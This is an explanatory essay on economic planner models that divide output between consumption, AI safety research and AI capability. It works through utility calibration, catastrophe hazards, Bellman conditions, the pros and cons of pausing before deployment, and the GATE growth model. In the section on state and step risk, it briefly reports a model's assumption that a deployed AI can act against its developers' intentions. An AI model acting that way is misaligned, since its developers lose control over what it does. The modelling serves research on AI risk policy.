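# How a social planner would divide resources between consumption, AI safety and AI capability: the formal models

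## What the planner chooses and how welfare is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. It could raise living standards enormously, but many AI researchers warn that it could also cause human extinction. In recent years, economists and philosophers have written formal models of how a society should spend its resources when both outcomes are possible.

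In these models, society divides each year's output between current consumption, AI safety and AI capability. Safety spending funds research that makes AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, tests the systems or examines their internal workings, while capability spending goes to the chips, electricity and research that bring AGI closer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes the same choice inside a single AI company, which divides its limited computing power between serving paying customers, safety research and building stronger models.

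Dividing these resources is harder than setting an ordinary budget because capability spending also affects when AGI arrives. It takes money that safety research could have used and leaves that research fewer years to run. If safety researchers add the same amount of knowledge every year, and heavy capability spending brings AGI in ten years instead of twenty, they will have half as much knowledge to protect people with when it arrives. But every year of delay is also a year without any benefits AGI would have brought. To weigh the added safety against the lost benefits, the models need a decision-maker and a measure of welfare.

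### The social planner

The decision-maker is a social planner, an imagined person who controls all of society's resources, wants to maximise everyone's welfare, and has no rivals. Economists solve the planner's problem first because it separates what would be best from what institutions will actually do. For example, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones deliberately left Medicare and employer insurance out of their model and asked how much the United States should spend on health if the only aim were welfare.

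With AI, the answers to the two questions may differ greatly. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms and find a critical market size above which the firms race for AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value. A planner would drop such a project. Judging whether a race is too fast requires knowing the right speed, which the planner's solution provides. That solution is a benchmark, not advice to any company or country, because a real developer that slows down has to worry about who overtakes it.

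### Discounting

The planner adds up welfare over time, giving less weight to later years. In the simplest case, with a constant population, welfare per person is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) dt, from now to the indefinite future.

Here c_t is consumption per person at time t, and u(c_t) is flow utility, the welfare a person gets per year from consuming that much. The discount rate ρ is the yearly rate at which the planner marks down future welfare. At ρ = 2 percent, welfare 10 years away counts for e^(−0.2), or 82 percent, of the same welfare today. This falls to 37 percent at 50 years and 14 percent at 100 years. A constant flow of utility lasting forever adds up to u/ρ, which at 2 percent is 50 times one year's utility. The years after the first century contribute 14 percent of that total.

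The planner discounts welfare, not money. A dollar may add less to welfare in a hundred years because people will be richer, but the function u accounts for that separately.

Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that if the planner counts everyone alive, steady population growth at rate n lowers the effective discount rate to ρ − n. With 2 percent discounting and 1 percent population growth, the weights at 10, 50 and 100 years become 90, 61 and 37 percent. People disagree a good deal about the right value of ρ and about how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

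### Utility, and why death is zero

Nearly all of these models use one family of utility functions, called CRRA for "constant relative risk aversion":

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The number γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. Doubling a person's consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2 when γ = 1, by 4 when γ = 2 and by 8 when γ = 3. γ also determines attitudes to risk. With log utility (γ = 1), a person would accept a coin flip that doubles their consumption on heads and cuts it on tails as long as the cut is less than a half. The cut has to be less than a third when γ = 2 and less than about a quarter when γ = 3. These percentages are the same for rich and poor, which is why this is called constant relative risk aversion.

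The constant ū makes no difference to the coin flip, because the person is alive and gets ū either way. Most of economics can drop ū for the same reason. But ū matters when one of the outcomes is death, because the person gets it only if they survive. Hall and Jones stress that adding a constant to utility raises the value of living longer relative to the value of consuming more.

The modeller can assign any utility to death, and the convention is zero. The modeller then has to make sure that being alive has positive utility. With γ = 2, the consumption term is −1/c, which is negative however rich people get. Without a positive ū, the planner would rank extinction above every standard of living.

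The term −1/c also puts a ceiling on utility. As consumption grows without limit, −1/c rises towards zero, so utility rises towards ū but never exceeds it. There is a ceiling for every γ above 1. Even if AI made consumption infinite, each person's flow utility would be only ū. With log utility or any γ below 1, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption gives infinite utility.

The models usually give catastrophe the same value as death. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) assumes that utility is zero forever after an existential catastrophe. Aschenbrenner defends this as exactly right for extinction and roughly right for events such as a war that permanently returns people to the Stone Age. He acknowledges that the assumption leaves out a slow, irreversible spread of authoritarian government, in which people go on living. It also leaves out futures worse than extinction,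 which would need negative utility.

### What a year of life is worth

Modellers estimate ū from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If each of ten thousand people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is about the usual figure for the United States. Jones divides it by the forty years a typical 40-year-old has left, which gives $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption.

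The matching quantity in the model is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The top is the utility a person loses by losing a year. Marginal utility u′(c), the value of one more unit of consumption, converts that loss into consumption units, and dividing by c expresses it in years of consumption. For CRRA utility u′(c) = c^(−γ), and the formula becomes

v(c) = ū c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

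With today's consumption set to 1, requiring v(1) = 6 gives ū − 1 = 6 when γ = 2, so ū = 7 and u(c) = 7 − 1/c. With log utility, ū = 6 and u(c) = 6 + log c. Both functions give a flow utility of 6 today, which makes them easy to compare as people get richer.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Log utility: u(c), which equals v(c) | γ = 2: u(c) | γ = 2: v(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 13 |
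| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 69 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 | 384 |
| No limit | No ceiling | Approaches 7 | No ceiling |

With γ = 2, no amount of wealth can add more than 1 unit to the value of a year, while extinction takes away 6. Doubling consumption achieves half of the possible gain. With log utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption adds 4 units, and another 55-fold rise would add 4 more.

The last column shows why richer people in these models care more about safety. With γ = 2, when consumption doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 6 years of consumption to 13. Each of those years of consumption is also twice as large, so the dollar value of a year of life more than quadruples. Hall and Jones show that, in general, for γ above 1, the value of a year of life grows faster than consumption, at a rate approaching γ times consumption growth.

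Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same numbers to calculate that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

This calibration treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10 percent of the population as equally bad, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Many people think the extinction risk is worse, and *The A.I. Dilemma* concedes that their view could justify more caution than the model does.

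The formula also has a problem at low incomes. With γ = 2, flow utility turns negative when consumption falls below one-seventh of today's American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means that a life on less than that is worse than death, but a great many people live on less and plainly do not see it that way. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2011) dismisses the threshold as very low for plausible parameter values. At these values, however, it is higher than average consumption in many poor countries. This does not matter in a model where everyone starts at the American average and gets richer, but it is a good reason not to apply the formula to the world's poor.

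### Turning a hazard into a probability

Most of the models describe danger with a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up. Gan's example is a hazard of 0.01 a month lasting a year, for a cumulative hazard H of 0.12. The chance of catastrophe within the year is

1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

A 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month adds up to a little under 12 percent over a year, because the danger in December only matters if everyone survived the earlier months. The difference from simply adding the monthly risks is negligible when the risks are small. When they are large, halving the cumulative hazard, H, cuts the chance of catastrophe by less than half. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to H = 1.39. Safety work that halves H to 0.69 lowers the chance to 50 percent, and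 a second halving lowers it to 29 percent.

A hazard that stays constant forever, however small, makes eventual catastrophe certain because the cumulative hazard H grows without limit. Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for H to stay finite.

Putting hazard and welfare together, the planner multiplies each future year's utility by the probability of surviving to enjoy it:

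W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × (probability of surviving to t) × u(c_t) dt.

A constant hazard works just like extra discounting. With a flow utility of 6 forever and a discount rate of 2 percent, welfare is 6/0.02 = 300. Adding a permanent hazard of 1 percent a year lowers welfare to 6/0.03 = 200. Suppose the technology that brings the hazard also makes everyone unimaginably rich at once. With γ = 2, utility rises to 7 and welfare to 233, which is well below 300, so the planner rejects the technology. With log utility and a 55-fold rise in consumption, welfare is about 10/0.03 = 333, so the planner accepts it. Both planners place the same value on a year of life today and differ only in how much utility they assign to being very rich.

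### State risk and step risk

State risk builds up with time spent in a given condition. An asteroid strike is the standard example, because if nobody can deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes with each advance to a new condition, however long the advance takes. Training a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows is a step risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call step risk "transition risk" in *Existential Risk and Growth*, which shares its title with Aschenbrenner's earlier draft.

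Suppose that living with today's AI carries a hazard of 0.01 a month, and that moving to the next level of capability adds 0.10 whenever it happens. The cumulative hazard is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22 if the move takes one year and 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34 if it takes two. Delay raises the total here because nobody uses the extra year to reduce either hazard. Whether slower progress lowers total risk depends on what people do with the time and on which kind of risk is larger.

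It is not obvious which kind of risk AI poses. The EA Forum lists AI as perhaps the clearest case of step risk. Gan includes both kinds, arguing that an AI model already in use can act against its developers' intentions and has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Including both seems safer in a formal model, since the modeller can set either hazard to zero.

### Where the models come from

Most of these methods were first developed for other problems, such as pollution. In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976), a planner divides fixed resources between consuming a good such as nuclear energy and cleaning up the resulting pollution. If the stock of pollution crosses an unknown threshold, disaster strikes and utility drops to zero. The planner therefore maximises discounted utility multiplied by the probability that disaster has not struck, much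 as in the AI models. Cropper found that such a problem can have two steady states, one with low consumption and low pollution and another with more of both, and that the choice between them depends heavily on how polluted the world already is. *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (Clarke and Reed, 1994) studies an irreversible catastrophe whose risk stays the same or rises as pollution accumulates.

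The utility function came from research on health. Hall and Jones wanted to explain why the share of American spending that goes to health care tripled, from about 5 percent in 1950 to 15 percent in 2000. They argued that another year of life adds much more to a rich person's welfare than a third car, so a country that gets richer should shift its spending towards staying alive. In *Life and Growth* (2016), the published version of the 2011 paper, Jones applied this argument to technology. Suppose most new ideas raise consumption but a rare one kills a great many people. A society that is already rich may then do best to slow innovation, or in some versions to stop it. Aschenbrenner's draft replaced the deaths of individuals with human extinction, with a hazard that rises with total consumption and falls with total safety spending.

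In all of these models, danger accompanies consumption or growth in general. The AI models add a single event, the arrival of AGI, which brings both the payoff and much of the danger. The planner can spend resources to change when it arrives.

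## The three-way allocation derived and worked through

Let y be a year's output, s safety spending and k capability spending. Consumption is whatever is left, c = y − s − k. The model below combines standard parts from economic research on innovation and on catastrophes, and does not come from any single paper. It has two versions because capability spending might either create a chance of a breakthrough each year or add to a running total that has to reach a certain size before AGI is possible.

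### AGI as a random breakthrough

Suppose first that AGI arrives at a hazard rate λ(k), which rises with capability spending k. Safety spending s adds to the safety stock S at a rate g(s). Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. When AGI arrives, society survives with probability q(S) and enjoys post-AGI welfare W. Otherwise it gets zero. If AGI arrives today, the expected value is therefore q(S)W.

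Let V(S) be the expected welfare of a society that does not have AGI yet, has safety stock S and will spend as well as possible from now on. Over a short time dt, people get utility u(c)dt from consuming, and AGI arrives with probability λ(k)dt. If it does not arrive, society carries on with a slightly larger safety stock, and the planner discounts that future slightly. Adding these up gives

V(S) = max { u(c)dt + λ(k)dt × q(S)W + (1 − ρdt − λ(k)dt) × [V(S) + g(s)V′(S)dt] },

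where V′(S) is the welfare gained from one more unit of safety knowledge, and "max" means that the planner picks the best s and k. Multiply out, drop the negligible terms in dt², cancel V(S) and divide by dt. The result is

ρV(S) = max { u(y − s − k) + g(s)V′(S) + λ(k)[q(S)W − V(S)] }.

Economists call this a Bellman equation. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, explains a similar one by treating a research project as an asset. An asset worth V has to earn a return of ρV each year to be worth holding, and the right side of the equation adds up the sources of that return. The first term, u(y − s − k), is the income, which here is the welfare people get from this year's consumption. The second, g(s)V′(S), is the steady gain in value as safety knowledge accumulates. The last term is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the sudden change in value when it does,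 which can be negative.

### What the planner equalises

At the best allocation, moving a dollar between any two of the three uses must not raise welfare. A dollar less consumption costs u′(c). A dollar more for safety adds g′(s) to the growth of knowledge, and each unit of knowledge is worth V′(S). A dollar more for capability raises the hazard rate by λ′(k), and arrival changes welfare by q(S)W − V(S). If the planner spends something on everything, then

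u′(c) = g′(s)V′(S) and

u′(c) = λ′(k)[q(S)W − V(S)].

Several published models cover only part of this problem. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) ask how fast a charitable funder should spend on safety, and assume the funder cannot affect when AGI arrives. Their funder therefore faces something like the safety condition but no capability condition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide resources between speed and safety, so more of one means less of the other. When the model also includes consumption, society can have more of both if people consume less.

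The bracket in the capability condition compares the value of having AGI now with V(S), the value of waiting, which includes everything the planner could still do to make AGI safer. If waiting is worth more, even very cheap progress towards AGI is a waste of money.

Suppose today's output is 1, the discount rate is 2 percent and utility is 7 − 1/c, the γ = 2 function calibrated above. Suppose also that AGI raises flow utility to its ceiling of 7. Then W = 7/0.02 = 350, compared with 300 for a society that never builds AGI. Building AGI now is better than never building it if q × 350 exceeds 300, that is, if the risk of catastrophe is below 14.3 percent.

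*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar threshold. The planner deploys AGI only if its value exceeds [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π, where π is the probability that AGI is aligned, D is the cost of ruin to each of two players and I is the cost of investing. If I is zero, the joint cost of ruin (2D) is 300 and the gain from AGI is 50, the threshold is again a 14.3 percent risk of misalignment.

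Passing that test is not enough to justify spending on capability now. Suppose the risk today is 10 percent, which makes AGI now worth 315. Let risk be 0.3e^(−10S), where S is society's total safety spending to date, measured in years of output. The planner could spend 10 percent of output on safety for one year, lowering the risk to 3.7 percent, and then spend 2 percent of output a year on capability. If that capability spending produces a hazard rate of 10 percent a year for AGI's arrival, the plan is worth about 330. That is more than 315, so the planner should spend nothing on capability this year, even though AGI now is better than never having it.

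All this assumes that AGI will not arrive unless the planner pays for it. If it might arrive anyway, for example as a by-product of ordinary computing research, the planner can cut capability spending to zero and still face the risk. The planner would then pay to slow progress, if that were possible.

### Why safety work is worth more when AGI is near

The safety condition depends on V′(S), and there is a simple formula for it when S stays fixed. With no growth in safety knowledge, the Bellman equation becomes ρV = u(c) + λ[q(S)W − V], or

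V = [u(c) + λq(S)W]/(ρ + λ).

Differentiating with respect to S gives

V′ = λq′(S)W/(ρ + λ).

A marginal unit of safety knowledge raises the chance of surviving AGI by q′(S), which is worth q′(S)W on the day AGI arrives. Multiplying by λ/(ρ + λ), the average discount factor on the arrival date, gives its value today. With a 2 percent discount rate, this factor is one-third when AGI has a 1 percent chance per year of arriving and five-sixths when it has a 10 percent chance, so the same research is worth two and a half times as much in the second case.

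Safety knowledge may also go out of date. Cook and Corlouer suggest that research on current language models might be little use if AGI comes decades later in some other form, and they assume a loss of 3 percent a year. If extra knowledge decays at rate δ, the fraction becomes λ/(ρ + δ + λ). With δ = 3 percent, it falls to one-sixth at a 1 percent hazard and to two-thirds at a 10 percent hazard, so the nearness of AGI now makes a fourfold difference.

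When the safety stock is still growing, the exact formula is V′ = [λq′(S)W + g(s)V″(S)]/(ρ + λ). The extra term, g(s)V″(S), is normally negative because later research will make today's research less necessary. It is zero once safety spending stops. In the example, if safety work is proportional to spending and the cost of capability is ignored, the planner stops spending on safety when one more dollar of it is worth a dollar of consumption. This happens when the risk at arrival has fallen to 0.03 percent at a 10 percent hazard, or 0.09 percent at a 1 percent hazard. Both risks are tiny because extinction, a loss of 350, is worth great effort to avoid even a century ahead.

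Cook and Corlouer get the same pattern from a richer model that they solve numerically. If making AGI safe is moderately difficult, their funder should spend about 30 percent of its capital a year if the median date for AGI is 2030, about 12 percent if it is 2040 and about 10 percent if it is 2050. Exceptions come from q′(S). In their model, the probability of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so early work on a very hard problem may achieve almost nothing until a lot more has accumulated. A funder facing such a problem occasionally does better by saving its money for the worlds where AGI comes late, even if it thinks AGI will probably come soon.

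Safety knowledge also makes capability spending more attractive. When S rises, the value of getting AGI now increases at the rate q′(S)W, while the value of waiting increases at only λq′(S)W/(ρ + λ), so the gap between them widens at the rate ρq′(S)W/(ρ + λ). Suppose AGI already has a 5 percent yearly hazard of arriving and safety can't be improved any further. If the risk is 10 percent, the gap is 4.3, and an extra 1 percent of output is worth spending on capability if it adds at least 0.23 percentage points to the hazard. If the risk is 1 percent, the gap is 13.3, and 0.075 points are enough. So a planner who starts with unsafe AI would normally spend on safety first and on capability later.

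### AGI as a required total

A random breakthrough has an odd feature. If society spends heavily for ten years and fails, its chance of success next year is the same as it was at the start. Doraszelski calls such models memoryless, and in them past research is worthless to anyone still looking for the discovery. The alternative that Doraszelski builds lets the hazard rate depend on both current effort and accumulated knowledge. Spending on research then has two benefits, an immediate chance of success and knowledge that helps later. If A is accumulated capability, the same reasoning changes the planner's capability condition to

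u′(c) = λ_k[q(S)W − V] + V_A,

where λ_k is the effect of current capability spending on the hazard and V_A is the value of having more accumulated capability.

*Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) begins with the opposite extreme. A firm must make a known amount of progress, L, to win a prize, and its spending determines how fast it progresses. Luck cannot bring early success, so today's spending helps only by adding progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also has capability rise to a fixed endpoint. Chips and algorithms last, so a required total seems closer to how AI has developed than a separate chance of success each year, although nobody knows how large the total is.

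Suppose AGI requires cumulative capability spending equal to 0.2 years of output. The planner picks constant shares, s for safety and k for capability, and AGI arrives after T = 0.2/k years. By then the safety stock is S = sT, and the risk is 0.3e^(−10S) as before. With no safety work, the risk is 30 percent. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Multiplying total welfare by ρ turns it into an equivalent constant flow, the steady level of utility that would be just as good:

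(1 − e^(−ρT)) × u(1 − s − k) + e^(−ρT) × 7 × (1 − risk).

On this scale, welfare is 6.00 if AGI is never built and would be 7 if safe AGI arrived today. If the planner spends 5 percent of output on safety and 2 percent on capability, AGI takes ten years and S reaches 0.5, so the risk is 0.3e^(−5), or 0.2 percent. Until then, people consume the other 93 percent of output, for a flow utility of 5.92. The first ten years carry 18 percent of the weight and later years carry 82 percent, so welfare is 0.18 × 5.92 + 0.82 × 6.99, or 6.79 using unrounded figures.

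| Safety share (s) | Capability share (k) | Years to AGI | Risk at arrival | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never | None | 6.00 |
| 5% | 2% | 10 | 0.2% | 6.79 |
| 5% | 5% | 4 | 4.1% | 6.65 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 11% | 6.21 |
| 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.5% | 6.91 |

If safety spending stays at 5 percent, switching from the ten-year plan to the two-year plan brings the benefits forward but raises the risk from 0.2 to 11 percent, and welfare falls most of the way back to what it would be without AGI. If the planner also raises safety spending to 20 percent, the two-year plan becomes the best in the table.

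Safety spending can rise without lowering annual consumption. The plan with 5 percent for safety and 10 percent for capability uses 15 percent of output. Swapping the two shares keeps that total the same, but doubles the time from two years to four, lowers the risk to 0.5 percent and raises welfare from 6.21 to 6.87. The 20 percent safety share adds only another 0.04, so most of the rushed plan's welfare loss came from how it divided spending between safety and capability.

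Constant shares are a simplification, but a fairly harmless one over a programme of a few years. Discounting makes it better to postpone sacrifices a little, and Grossman and Shapiro find that a firm should spend more as it nears the prize. Under the planner's version of this rule, consumption falls by ρ/γ, or 1 percent a year, until AGI arrives.

### Early arrivals and deliberate pauses

Safety depends heavily on whether capability spending buys a yearly chance of a breakthrough or adds up to a required total. Suppose the plan still spends 5 percent on safety and 2 percent on capability, but the capability money now buys a constant 10 percent yearly hazard of a breakthrough. AGI still takes ten years on average, but the average risk at arrival rises from 0.2 percent to 0.3 × 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 5 percent, and welfare falls from 6.79 to 6.48. AGI has an 18 percent chance of arriving within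 the first two years, when the risk is still 11 percent or more, and the low risk in the cases where it arrives late does not make up for this.

For an ordinary invention, the uncertainty would be welcome. Grossman and Shapiro prove that a firm prefers a project of uncertain difficulty to one of known difficulty if both are equally hard on average. An early success brings the prize forward, and discounting reduces the loss from a late one. The same is true of AGI if the risk is 0.2 percent whenever it arrives, with random arrival giving a welfare of 6.81, slightly better than the 6.79 from a certain date. But early success is no longer an advantage once safety needs time to accumulate.

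When the capability work has a required total, the planner can also finish it and then wait before deploying the system. Suppose society follows the rushed two-year plan, then leaves the finished system switched off for another eight years while still spending 5 percent of output on safety. The risk falls from 11 to 0.2 percent and welfare rises from 6.21 to 6.79, about the same as when the capability work itself takes ten years. The abstract of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2026), favours a brief pause before deployment for many parameter settings: "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The planner cannot pause this way in the random-breakthrough version above, because there a breakthrough deploys AGI immediately.

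The example makes such a pause look easier than it would be. It assumes that the finished system poses no danger while it is off and that nobody else switches it on. It also assumes that safety researchers learn as much before the system exists as they do afterwards. If they learn more once it exists, building early and waiting would be better than a slow approach.

### Why the ratio of safety to capability spending sets the risk

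In the required-total version, capability spending determines how long safety work can continue. The final safety stock is S = sT = 0.2 × s/k, so

risk at arrival = 0.3e^(−2s/k).

Risk depends only on the ratio of safety to capability spending. A plan with 4 percent for safety and 2 percent for capability has the same 0.5 percent risk as one with 20 and 10 percent. The smaller plan takes ten years and gives welfare of 6.78, while the larger takes two years and gives 6.91. If money can replace time this easily, the planner should spend heavily for a short time.

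The planner does not finish in a week because spending that fast would leave too little for consumption. Suppose the capability and safety work together require R years of output. Spending a share x of output finishes the work in R/x years, and during that time utility is 1/(1 − x) below its post-AGI level of 7. When the risk at arrival is small, the total loss is roughly proportional to R/[x(1 − x)], which is smallest at x = ½. The planner should therefore devote half of all output to the project, whatever its size. In the example, the best constant plan spends about 37 percent of output on safety and 13 percent on capability. It finishes in eighteen months with a 0.1 percent risk and a welfare of 6.93.

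I would not take that as advice, and neither should a planner, because it relies on safety work being exactly proportional to spending.

Grossman and Shapiro rule out such proportionality for their firm by assuming that each increase in the spending rate c adds less to the rate of progress f(c). They find that when the project ends, the firm should be spending at the rate where the return on the prize plus current spending equals f(c)/f′(c). If progress were proportional to spending, the right side would equal current spending, so no finite rate would satisfy the equation and the firm would always want to spend faster. In the planner's example, only the pain of low consumption limits the rate of spending.

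### Diminishing returns make speed costly

Twenty researchers working for one year may learn less than two researchers working for ten. To capture this, suppose that effective safety work grows with the square root of spending, scaled as √(0.05s) so that a 5 percent share buys as much as before. The risk at arrival then depends on √s/k, so doubling both shares now raises the risk instead of leaving it unchanged. To build the same safety stock in half the time, the planner has to quadruple the rate of safety spending, which doubles total safety spending.

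Building a safety stock of 0.5 takes ten years at 5 percent of output. Building it in five years takes 20 percent, and building it in two would take 125 percent, more than society produces. The two-year plan with 20 percent for safety and 10 percent for capability now carries a 4.1 percent risk, up from 0.5 percent. Its welfare falls from 6.91 to 6.67, below the 6.79 of the ten-year plan.

Cook and Corlouer assume even weaker returns, with an exponent of 0.3, so doubling research spending produces only 1.23 times as much growth in knowledge. Their 90 percent range runs from 0.1 to 0.6, which includes the square root (0.5) but not proportional returns (1). The exponent is a guess, and they say they spent as little as five minutes on some of their parameters. With the other numbers unchanged, the best constant plans are as follows.

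| Returns to the rate of safety spending | Best shares (s, k) | Years to AGI | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 37%, 13% | 1.5 | 6.93 |
| Square root | 27%, 5% | 4 | 6.87 |
| Exponent of 0.3 | 20%, 3.6% | 5.5 | 6.83 |

The best programme becomes about three to four times as long, but a planner who knows the returns and adapts to them loses little welfare. The loss is larger if the planner assumes that returns are proportional and runs the two-year programme when the exponent is really 0.3. The risk is then 6.6 percent and welfare is 6.50.

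Capability spending probably has diminishing returns too, which is another reason to go slower. Suppose capability progress also follows the square root of spending, scaled to match the proportional case at 2 percent of output. Finishing in two years instead of ten then takes 50 percent of output, rather than the 10 percent needed if progress were proportional to spending. Gan uses square roots for both kinds of research. In that model's baseline, half of the safety learning also continues without any dedicated computing power, for example because the lab learns from models already in use, and more spending can't speed up that half.

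Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives good reasons to expect diminishing returns. Two teams doing the same research produce little more than one, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a large group has to divide its work and combine what it finds. *AgentRxiv* (2025) provides a small illustration from an experiment with AI agents. Three automated laboratories working in parallel reached performance milestones sooner than a single one, but the total cost was $279.6 instead of $92.0.

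Trammell goes further and argues that today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use at once. A square root has no such limit, since enough money always buys more speed. If safety research could absorb only 5 percent of output, the two-year plan with a 20 percent safety share would waste three-quarters of its safety money and leave the risk at 11 percent. Its welfare would be 6.20, slightly lower than if it had spent only 5 percent on safety.

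Nobody has measured the exponent for AI safety research, and it is hard to measure for research in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that when progress per researcher falls as more researchers are added, they may be getting in one another's way, or the remaining problems may be harder. Harder problems take more effort at any pace, so only the first explanation implies that going faster requires more total effort. Trammell suggests separating the two by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period.

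Using AIs as researchers could also change the exponent. AIs can start with identical knowledge and share their code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell thinks that automation could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. A short programme would then be safer than the square root implies. But some experiments would still have to wait for others, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the time available matters even if AIs do most or all of the safety research.

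## Consumption against capability investment without catastrophe: the GATE model

If AGI carried no danger, the planner would spend nothing on safety and would divide resources only between consumption and capability. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues model that choice in *GATE* (2025), published through Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, which links a technical process to a model of the whole economy so that each affects the other.

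The planner starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion a year and divides it five ways: consumption, AI chips and data centres, research on better chips, research on better AI software, and ordinary capital such as factories. Capability spending, k, is the total spent on chips, data centres and the two kinds of research. AGI has no single arrival date because AI takes over one task after another until it can do them all, and the extra output helps to pay for automating more tasks. Progress depends on accumulated investment, as in the required-total version of the planner's problem.

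### From spending to computing power

Capability spending produces effective compute, which is the number of calculations the world's AI chips can do in a year multiplied by how efficiently software uses them. Better hardware designs improve only new chips, but better software also improves every chip already installed.

For both kinds of research, efficiency E grows at the rate

θ × E^(−φ) × I^λ,

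where I is yearly research spending, θ is a constant that matches the formula to current progress, φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much a bigger budget helps. Erdil and colleagues set λ to 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by only 10 percent. With the square root used earlier, it would be 41 percent. The evidence for 0.14 is thin. They start from an estimate of 0.4 for researchers' work on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good data, and multiply it by 0.35 because larger budgets also push up the price of research.

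Buying chips quickly is expensive too. If x is the number of chips added in a year as a fraction of those already installed, then at the default settings each chip costs

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1]/(8x)

times its normal price. Adding 10 percent to the stock raises the price per chip by about a third. Adding 100 percent makes each chip ten times as expensive, and adding 200 percent makes it 39 times as expensive. Chip factories take about two years to build and need specialised equipment, so the authors chose a much steeper cost than the one they use for ordinary capital. About 30 percent of the chips also wear out each year.

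### From computing power to automated tasks

GATE ranks all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest to automate. The share that AI can do depends mainly on how much effective compute went into training the largest AI model. Letting a model work longer on each problem also raises this share, and can replace up to about a 300-fold increase in training compute.

At the start, AI can do 10 percent of tasks. Automating all of them takes 10^36.5 operations of training compute, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest training run at the beginning of 2025. The share automated stays at 10 percent until compute reaches about 10^30.6 operations, and then each tenfold increase automates about another 15 percent of all tasks.

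The planner also needs computing power to run the trained models as "digital workers". Matching one human worker for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest, a billion times as many. A larger training run reduces the number of operations the hard tasks require but leaves less computing power for performing them.

### From automation to output

Output depends on ordinary capital and on a measure that combines the labour on every task. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of labour on one limits how much the others can add to output. For example, unlimited AI accountants would not make an economy infinitely rich if it still needed human nurses.

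Under the default settings, partial automation can raise output only up to a limit. The table compares output in an economy without automation with the largest possible output when AI provides unlimited labour on some share of tasks and ordinary capital stays the same.

| Share of tasks automated | Workers can move to the remaining tasks | Workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
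| 50% | 3.1 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 7.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 10 times |

Automating the last tasks is worth far more than automating the first, which gives the planner a strong reason to keep investing through years of modest returns. Once AI can do every task, society can build labour the way it builds machines, so the supply of human workers no longer limits output.

### What the planner maximises

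The planner chooses the path of spending that maximises

∫ e^(−(ρ−n)t) × [c^(1−γ) − 1]/(1−γ) dt,

where n is population growth. By default ρ is 5 percent, n is 0.25 percent and γ is 1.45. The planner therefore discounts at 4.75 percent a year, so welfare 10 years away counts for 62 percent of the same welfare today, and welfare 50 years away for 9 percent.

A 5 percent discount rate makes the planner impatient, and the reasoning behind it is questionable. Erdil and colleagues chose it from the 3 to 7 percent range that developed countries use for public projects. Those rates usually apply to money and already allow for people getting richer. GATE's utility function allows for that too, so the model probably counts growth twice. A lower rate would make the planner invest even more.

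With γ at 1.45, the value of extra consumption falls more slowly as consumption rises than in the earlier γ = 2 examples. Doubling consumption gives 27 percent of the greatest possible gain in utility instead of 50 percent, and a tenfold increase gives 65 percent instead of 90 percent.

### How much the planner invests

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. World output then grows by 23 percent in 2027, up from a recent average of about 3 percent a year. Growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, but AI must automate roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks for growth to exceed 30 percent.

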